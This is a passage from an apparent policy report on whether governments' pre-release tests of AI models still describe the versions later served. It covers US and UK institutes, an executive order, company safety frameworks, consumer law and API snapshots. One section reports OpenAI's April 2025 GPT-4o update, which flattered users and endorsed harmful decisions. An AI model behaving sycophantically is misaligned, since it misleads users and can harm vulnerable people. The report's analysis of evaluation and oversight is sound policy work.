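CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on leading models that the developers had not released. Those models have no version served to users that could be compared with the one CAISI tested. If a developer later trains one of them further and releases it under a new name, CAISI's results are for an earlier version of the public model, and the developer knows better than CAISI how much the two differ.

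The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Classified settings make publication even harder, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified settings.

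A developer that deceives CAISI could face criminal liability even if its agreement is unenforceable. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction. A company could break that law by giving CAISI a checkpoint specially modified to behave more safely and calling it the release candidate. If the model changes later, saying nothing is generally an offence only if the company had a duty to disclose the change. Whether the agreements require notice of changes could therefore affect whether a company's silence is a crime.

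### Testing a version that the public never gets

The institutes measure capability on versions of the model with reduced safeguards, which differ by design from the served model. They do this because safeguards can fail. Someone may find a way around the refusals, a thief may copy the weights and train the refusals away, or the developer may loosen a filter that annoys customers. To know how much harm could follow, a government has to measure what the model can do without safeguards.

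The result of testing a model without safeguards is useful as an upper limit on its capabilities. If that version can't plan a cyberattack, the same model with refusals and filters added almost certainly can't either. But the limit applies to the public version only if that version is no more capable than the one the institute tested, and testing the public version alone will rarely show whether this is true.

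Suppose CAISI gives 200 hacking tasks to a version without safeguards, which solves 84 of them, or 42%. After release, CAISI gives the same tasks to the public version, which refuses 110 and solves 39 of the other 90, for a score of 19.5%. Without the refusals, its score could be anywhere from 19.5%, if it can solve none of the refused tasks, to 74.5% (149 out of 200), if it can solve all of them. CAISI therefore can't tell from this result whether the public version is a weaker model, the same model or a much stronger one.

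CAISI can do better by comparing the two versions on the 90 tasks that both attempted. If the tested version solved 38 of these and the public version solved 39, there is no sign of a change. If the public version solved 60, it has almost certainly improved. But this comparison leaves out the tasks that the public version refuses, which are probably the most dangerous ones. To test those, CAISI needs a version of the *current* model without safeguards. NIST's announcement does not specify whether access after release includes one.

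A developer would first have to show where the served weights came from before applying the original test result to the served model. If matching hashes can't settle this, the developer would need training records showing that the tested checkpoint had no further training except safety training before it was served. The developer would also have to show that users get no tools or computing budget beyond what the testers had.

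Even then, the upper limit can be wrong. A developer may produce the version without safeguards by training a finished model to stop refusing, and that extra training can damage other skills. The institute would then be testing a model slightly worse at the relevant tasks than the public one. Running both versions on harmless tasks that use similar skills, such as ordinary programming, would reveal any large difference.

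Testing a version of the model that never refuses doesn't show whether the safeguards work, so someone has to test those separately on the served configuration, with its actual system prompt and filters. A press release saying that a government institute "tested the model" could refer to either kind of test.

### What developers and institutes have published about versions

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model is unusually specific about which version was tested. It distinguishes a near-final checkpoint from the one released on 5 December. External testers used the near-final checkpoint, as did OpenAI's own staff when they tested for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI then did more post-training, which made the model better at following instructions and formatting its answers correctly, and decided that the earlier results still applied.

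The two institutes' joint evaluation of o1, published later the same month, is a reason to want evidence for that decision. The version they tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The evaluators adapted their own software to help it recover from errors, and cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. If they had the near-final checkpoint, OpenAI's later training improved something close to the weakness that had lowered the scores. Even a small change to a model can raise its scores substantially if it fixes a weakness that was limiting the model's other abilities.

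Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the kinds of version that outside evaluators received. A reader would also need an identifier, such as a hash, to match a particular institute's result to the weights on Anthropic's servers.

Open models are easier to identify. When CAISI evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. Anyone can download the same files and compare hashes. This establishes which models CAISI tested, but DeepSeek could still run different weights, add filters or change the system prompt in its own app.

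Testing can also be meant to change the product, so that the public gets a different version from the one tested. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. After that, the public was using a safer version than the one CAISI had examined. NIST lists "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its 2026 agreements, and a strict duty to serve the same version that was tested would hinder such repairs.

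Developers and institutes described their versions in these documents voluntarily and without a common format, so one document may name a checkpoint while another names only a product. A requirement to state the tested checkpoint, the test date, the safeguards removed and every later change to the weights would add perhaps half a page to a system card.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a second route for federal testing, focused on hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to carry out section 3.

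Section 3(a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and for a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, they could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". They could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

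Under section 3(c), none of these provisions authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The government therefore can't use section 3 to stop a developer from releasing a model or, by the same reasoning, from updating one.

The timing makes a mismatch between the tested and served models more likely. The government's 30 days of access come before release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 February and the public on 1 March, that access could begin on 2 January, 58 days before the public launch. The order also invites developers to submit models "under development", which they will probably keep training, but doesn't require them to submit the final checkpoint as well.

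An update could also push a model over the threshold after release. For example, a model might fall just short in January, then become much better at finding software flaws after three weeks of training on programming in April. The developer may not be able to tell whether the new version qualifies, because the benchmark is classified. The developer can ask the government, but section 3 doesn't require it to. An improvement in biology wouldn't matter, because the threshold concerns only hacking.

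The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes adding independent assessors. The Congressional Research Service worries that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to identify the risks. Model updates worsen each of these problems, because a developer can take part fully at launch and never submit an update.

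### A framework of seven pages

The framework was supposed to fill in what section 3 left open. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in early August that the administration had finished it on time, according to a White House official. The government showed it to selected technology companies but not to the public. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to release it.

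Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the matter was urgent because new models were already going through the secret review. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported.

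When the government refused to release the records, it had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which contains 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document of 31 July called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI companies, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government's reasons for withholding the records included national security and commercial confidentiality.

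The messages show that the arrangement was operating, and had begun before the framework was finished. Seven pages leave room for a clause on changed models, but not for detailed rules about checkpoints, tolerances and notice periods, unless those are in another document. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks more basic questions, such as which models the framework covers. Keeping the benchmark secret has a plausible purpose, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it and might help attackers too. It is much harder to see how disclosing whether developers must report updates could endanger national security.

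### How voluntary the reviews are

On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* emphasises that the public lost access to the models as a result.

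OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks later, on 26 June, as a preview only for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. The Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of the administration, concludes that the reviews are voluntary "in name only". It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects mainly that the president acted in secret and without clear authority from Congress.

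This shows that the government has more power over developers than the voluntary agreements suggest. A company that tested one version with the government and then served a more dangerous one would have to consider that officials might restrict the product, whatever the agreement said. That threat could discourage a blatant substitution, but it is a poor replacement for a rule because developers can't know in advance which updates would provoke a response, and officials can only respond to updates they hear about.

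The public also can't tell from an approval for "GPT-5.6" which weights the government meant, or whether OpenAI would need another approval for a version retrained in September. OpenAI launched the model publicly thirteen days after the preview. It may have served the same weights on both dates, or it may have changed them to fix faults that its partners found.

The Trump administration's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals in a nonbinding accord on 3 December. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. Auditors could compare the tested and served versions of a model if their terms of engagement included deployment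 records, but nobody has yet published such terms.

### Britain's institute

AISI is a government research and testing body, not a regulator. No statute lets it demand a model, inspect a developer's servers, delay a release or fine a company that changes a model after a test. It depends on developers' goodwill and their interest in free expert testing and good relations with the British government.

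OpenAI's and Anthropic's willingness to share models with AISI depends partly on the US government. In September 2026, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. The aim was reportedly to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

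The administration withdrew the request within about three weeks, according to a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the report. The administration and the two companies did not immediately comment. The evidence for both the request and its withdrawal therefore comes from newspapers' sources, which agree with each other.

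The order in which governments test a model affects which version each one sees. For example, American officials might receive a checkpoint on 4 January and finish their review on 3 February, with public release due on 1 March. If the developer has kept training in the meantime, the UK's AISI may receive a February checkpoint. The two governments would then report on different weights under the same model name, and the public might get a third set in March. If the developer instead freezes the model until AISI has tested it, both governments see the same version, but AISI has at most 26 days before the launch, and the company loses a month of improvements.

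Joint testing avoids much of this problem because both institutes can test the same checkpoint at the same time, as they could with o1. However, it does not oblige the developer to release that checkpoint. After release, AISI can use the public product like any other customer and publish what it finds, which may be its best protection against a developer that changes a model without telling AISI.

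### The five changes after an institute's test

Suppose CAISI is the evaluator in the running example. In January 2027 it tests a version of the checkpoint without refusals or filters. It lets the model run code but doesn't give it a web browser, and it allows twice as much computing per answer as users will get in March. None of the five changes would break any publicly known term, but they differ in how much of CAISI's January result would still apply.

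| Change in 2027 | Is January's result still an upper limit on capability? | What CAISI would need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April: post-training | No | The new version without safeguards |
| 3 May: quantisation | Very probably | A test of refusals on the public version |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | For running code, but not for the browser | A new test with the browser |
| 1 July: computing budget | No, because four times the budget exceeds what CAISI allowed | A new test with the larger budget |
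| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | Probably, if the smaller model is weaker at everything relevant | Tests of the smaller model and its safeguards |

The April training undermines the earlier test results the most, because it targets programming, a skill closely related to hacking. CAISI could ask for the new version under its right of access after release, but it would first have to learn that the version exists, and the developer didn't announce it. The developer could also ask the NSA whether the retrained model is now a covered frontier model, but it has a reason not to ask if it suspects the answer is yes.

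CAISI could have avoided some of this work if it had tested in January with a browser and five times the planned computing budget. The result would then have covered the June and July changes. Evaluators can't anticipate every tool or budget, but a result stays valid for longer if they test well beyond the planned settings. This doesn't work in the same way for new training, although fine-tuning the model on programming before the test would give some idea of what the April update might add.

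The August change shows the limits of testing for capability alone. A smaller model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous in that respect, so CAISI's upper limit probably holds. But the smaller model may also have weaker refusals and give harmful help that is well within its abilities. CAISI's January test can't reveal this, because CAISI tested a different model with its refusals removed.

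## Companies' voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

The full terms of the institutes' testing agreements are not public, but developers have also made public commitments. Since 2023 the leading companies have signed several joint pledges with governments. Most have also published a *safety framework*, which sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does about the results. Neither the pledges nor the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit a company to serving the tested version. The frameworks provide for new assessments after some changes, but each company decides whether a change is big enough to need one.

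### The joint pledges

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the Biden administration to have their systems tested "before their release" (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The full text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applies this to "all major public releases of new models within scope". The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new release. These commitments may not cover an update released under an old name. The same may be true of CAISI's 2024 agreements, which refer to "major new models".

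The commitments are also narrow in scope, covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, they cover nearly every leading model since then, but if it moves, they cover only a model more powerful than all its rivals. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second text for additional companies, compares a model with the signatory's own most advanced one. A quantised copy of a model is out of scope under all of these readings.

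The 2023 commitments may no longer apply. The companies intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and a signatory could argue that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have met that condition. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, pointed out that the commitments also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

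At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system", according to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The word "including" implies that assessment continues after release, and "system" extends it to tools and filters. The companies also promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk, to monitor how close a model comes to them, and not to deploy a model if they can't keep its risk below a threshold.

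The Seoul commitments set no interval for reassessment, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so an older model can fall outside them while millions of people still use it. Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is newer but hardly more specific. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities across the model lifecycle". Signatories would therefore already have promised to obey any rule on changed models that a national authority adopted. Developers also promise to disclose capabilities and known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support independent evaluation. The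 declaration doesn't tie these disclosures to a model version or require developers to repeat them after an update.

Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. This could become useful if the format included a field for the exact version tested. The Dutch government's copy lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* the French group CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks enforcement power.

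Six companies had signed another voluntary text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump in late September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

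### What triggers a new assessment

The companies' own frameworks are more detailed. The early ones set numerical triggers for evaluation, often based on *effective compute*, which is the computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 set the trigger at a doubling. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

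These triggers were crude. The April post-training in the running example multiplies the original compute by 1.02, before any allowance for better methods, so it would have met none of the compute triggers. But someone with the company's records could have checked whether the company had kept to them. All three companies have since moved to descriptions that require judgement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It relies mainly on periodic reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. A retrained or quantised model therefore comes up for review eventually, whatever its name. But an update released the day after a coverage date might not appear in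 a Risk Report for about seven months, because the current report can come out 30 days later and the next one six months after that.

Large improvements require faster reporting. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model too. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". Anthropic must also either keep its safeguards as the latest Risk Report describes them or record and report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It must make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This is a sensible rule for changes to filters and monitoring, although the public may not learn of a change until months later.

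Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether an assessment is adequate. They share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the report. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

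The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains and significant changes in deployment conditions that make earlier reports inapplicable. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule leadership. The framework addresses changes made under an existing model name more directly than Anthropic's policy does. However, it is partly circular, because a company usually has to run some tests to find out that an update's gains were unexpectedly large.

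The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of that model get a further assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Internal governance bodies review the results. The duty to assess ends when the company retires the model or releases a more capable one. The wording is close to that of the EU Code of Practice, which Google had agreed to sign.

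| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | A plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards don't address | First release, then material gains |
| Old numerical trigger | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training | Twofold effective compute | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress |
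| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership; a board committee can overrule it | Internal governance bodies |
| Changes under an existing name | All in the periodic report; large gains sooner | Yes, if they make earlier reports inapplicable or bring unexpectedly large gains | Yes, if capabilities or performance improve enough |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' frameworks and finds that they share features such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. These features determine how a company responds to a bad test result, so they help little if the company never tests the updated model.

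Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company could notice an update that nobody had assessed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. If that access includes deployment records, they could compare the model in service with the one described in the latest report. The arrangement is voluntary, and Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

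### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users excessively, praised bad ideas and endorsed harmful decisions. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce this behaviour and began restoring the previous version the next day.

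In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI traced the problem to post-training. Developers often train a model by rewarding answers that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The company had also changed how the model used fresh data and users' saved memories, and it thought that each change might have been harmless alone.

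Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those to the old version. The quantitative results looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because of the quantitative results and later called this the wrong decision.

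OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery and let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update properly because it had expected a subtle change, and promised to announce future ChatGPT updates whether subtle or not. If the developer in the running example had made and kept that last promise, users would at least have known that the model changed in April. But OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, and its safety framework doesn't contain it.

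The update doesn't seem to have broken any commitment then in force. The White House commitments didn't apply because the update wasn't a new model more powerful than the industry frontier. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks, and flattery probably isn't one, although it may have harmed some users in distress. OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. The new version tracked dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which the 2023 draft had tracked, but a test of whether a model can change people's minds might not have caught flattery.

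The best argument for a breach relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which included not being sycophantic. The updated GPT-4o plainly fell short of this. But the Model Spec describes OpenAI's goals and doesn't guarantee that every version will meet them.

### The case for flexible triggers, and the reply

Developers update their models often, and a full assessment after every change would delay the many updates that fix problems. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o under the same name when it added an emergency prompt to reduce the model's flattery and when it restored the older version. If OpenAI had needed weeks of testing before making these changes, users would have been left with the flattering version during that time.

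Anthropic has also had difficulty with fixed intervals between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and says that the delay improved the evaluations. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month interval had led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

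This is a strong argument against testing every change, but the old numerical triggers did not require that. They required reassessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training, so companies did not have to reassess a model after each small repair. A company could keep such a rule as a backstop and use its judgement between required reassessments. Anthropic's periodic report partly serves this purpose, though it covers risks and need not include new tests of every version.

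Whether an update counts as significant depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose a company analyses a model that scores 50 on a capability index, regards a gain of 10 points as significant, and then releases monthly updates that each add 4. No update is significant compared with the version before it, but the third is significant compared with the model the company analysed, because it scores 62. Anthropic's wording suggests the second method, since it compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Without a published threshold, though, outsiders can't tell when the company should have acted.

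Critics object mainly to companies deciding for themselves how much flexibility to allow. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

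The blogger thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalls Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The complaint is serious, but it concerns trust more than any breach of the text, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the revisions only clarified the wording or strengthened oversight, but a reader who relies on a particular sentence has to keep checking that it is still there.

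### The five changes under the three frameworks

The developer in the running example would have considerably different duties depending on which of these frameworks it had adopted. In the Anthropic column, the developer publishes a Risk Report on 31 March 2027, so the next is due by 30 September.

| Change in 2027 | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
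| 5 April: post-training | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable | New assessment if the gain is unexpectedly large | New assessment if performance improves materially |
| 3 May: quantisation | Next Risk Report | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| 1 June: system prompt and tools | Next Risk Report, unless the tools add a lot of capability | New assessment if the tools make the old reports inapplicable | New assessment if the tools add meaningful capabilities |
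| 1 July: computing budget | Next Risk Report, unless the gain is significant | New assessment if it makes the old reports inapplicable | New assessment if performance improves materially |
| 2 August: routing to a smaller model | Next Risk Report | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

Under Anthropic's policy, the April training could go 178 days without a Risk Report, but a report would eventually cover it even if the developer considered it trivial. Under the other two frameworks, the developer might assess the training before release or not at all. OpenAI's framework also has an exemption for a model that the developer already treats as dangerous in cybersecurity and whose safeguards were designed for that level. If such a model gets better at programming, it may not require a new assessment until its skills approach the next threshold.

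All three frameworks mostly miss quantisation and routing because they check mainly for gains in capability, not for weaker refusals. Anthropic's rule on keeping safeguards as described could cover weaker refusals, provided that somebody tests for them. Even the periodic report may give little detail on a minor model. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concentrates on Mythos 5 and a "Model 2" and gives the other models about a page.

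### When a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can become legally binding if a statute requires the company to keep it. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but these may not be the documents the public knows. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, says the company addresses requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. A promise that appears only in the better-known policy may therefore fall outside the duty to comply, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to it.

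Consumer law reaches further because it applies no matter which document contains the claim. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

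The FTC has used this power against technical claims. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings. In 2024 it acted against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. A developer that announced "the model you are using passed these tests" after replacing the model would be making the same sort of claim.

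The link on the hypothetical developer's website is a less certain case, as it is under SB 53. The FTC would have to show that consumers read the link as a statement about the current model and that this mattered to them, though it normally presumes that safety claims are material. The developer might answer that someone choosing a writing assistant doesn't care how it scored on a biological weapons test, but a hospital or school might care a good deal.

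Even a successful case wouldn't force the developer to serve the tested model. The developer could instead disclose that the results describe a checkpoint from January 2027 and keep serving a different one. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Zoom had to improve its security but paid the FTC nothing, whereas Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. Private individuals can't sue under Section 5, though many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims.

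Under Article 6 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct that it has told them it follows. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect a consumer's decision. A promise to "retest every model after 10% more training" would probably be firm and verifiable enough. The Seoul promise to assess risks across a model's lifecycle is much vaguer, and companies seldom mention it when selling subscriptions.

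Consumer law also does little to stop a company from weakening its framework openly. A company deceives people if it breaks a promise while still displaying it, but generally not if it withdraws the promise first. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes and the company to publish them by the day they take effect, so users may get no advance notice. OpenAI's framework allows looser safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In privacy cases, the FTC has objected when companies applied a weaker policy to data they had collected under a stricter one. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a model update, which affects only future answers, except perhaps for customers who had paid for a year in advance.

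A contract can prevent a developer from rewriting its safety commitments. A framework on a company's website isn't normally part of its agreement with a customer, but a buyer with enough bargaining power can have it included. The agreement should name the version of the framework, because a promise to follow it "as amended" would still let the developer change the terms.

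## Contracts with customers and government buyers

Developers already sell business customers model versions that should stay the same. These customers reach a model through an API and name it in every request. Some names are *snapshots*, which the provider promises to keep pointing to one fixed version. Others are *aliases*, which the provider moves to a newer version from time to time. A snapshot promise resembles an identity duty, but it only guarantees that the model a customer uses in June is the one it used in March. It doesn't guarantee that this model is the checkpoint an institute tested in January.

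### What a snapshot fixes

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the name that customers use in their requests. An updated version gets a new ID. But the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks each next word) can change under the same ID, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The August 2025 faults described earlier gave some customers worse answers, but they arose in this surrounding infrastructure, so they wouldn't have broken the promise.

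Anthropic doesn't define "configuration" or mention numerical precision, but serving a quantised copy under the old model ID would probably break its promise. It is less clear whether changing the default reasoning budget would. The provider's system prompt matters less for API customers than for users of a chat app, because API customers generally write their own.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent", but doesn't list the parts that stay fixed. Read literally, this promise is broader than Anthropic's, because it would also rule out adding a filter that changes the answers.

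OpenAI has changed how its models behave without changing their names. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the fix under the same model names and advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In August, OpenAI had also enabled gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, an image model with a date in its name, to make transparent backgrounds. OpenAI may not have changed the weights in either case, and customers presumably welcomed both changes, but a score for image tasks measured on 23 September no longer described GPT-6 Sol on 26 September.

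Anthropic's promise doesn't cover its safety classifiers, so the company can block a newly discovered jailbreak, and could also loosen a filter, without issuing a new ID.

### Testing one name and serving another

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version of that model. As of October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and it recommended using dated names in finished products.

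OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT's paying users currently get. OpenAI moved it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. The June version lasted 43 days, so a four-week test of chat-latest that began after 9 July would have ended after the alias had moved. The evaluator's report would then have named chat-latest, but customers who requested it would have received a newer model than the one the results described.

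Testing a snapshot avoids this problem, but the result applies only to people who use that snapshot. Most chat app users get whatever version the provider supplies. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort, so even two customers on the same snapshot may get different performance if they use different levels.

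### When a snapshot ends

Providers eventually retire their snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would retire them on 14 January 2027. Its retirement schedule doesn't explain the shorter period.

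Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promised in July 2025 to keep each generally available model available for at least 365 days after launch and to give 60 days' notice before retiring it. Requests to a retired model return an error. This is inconvenient, but safer than passing the requests to a successor without telling the customer, because the error makes the change obvious.

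The notice period is also the time a customer has to test a replacement. The vendor of the hiring tool described earlier would have to rerun its applications through a new model and perhaps complete a new conformity assessment, and 60 days might not be enough. OpenAI may let some customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

### What a customer can do

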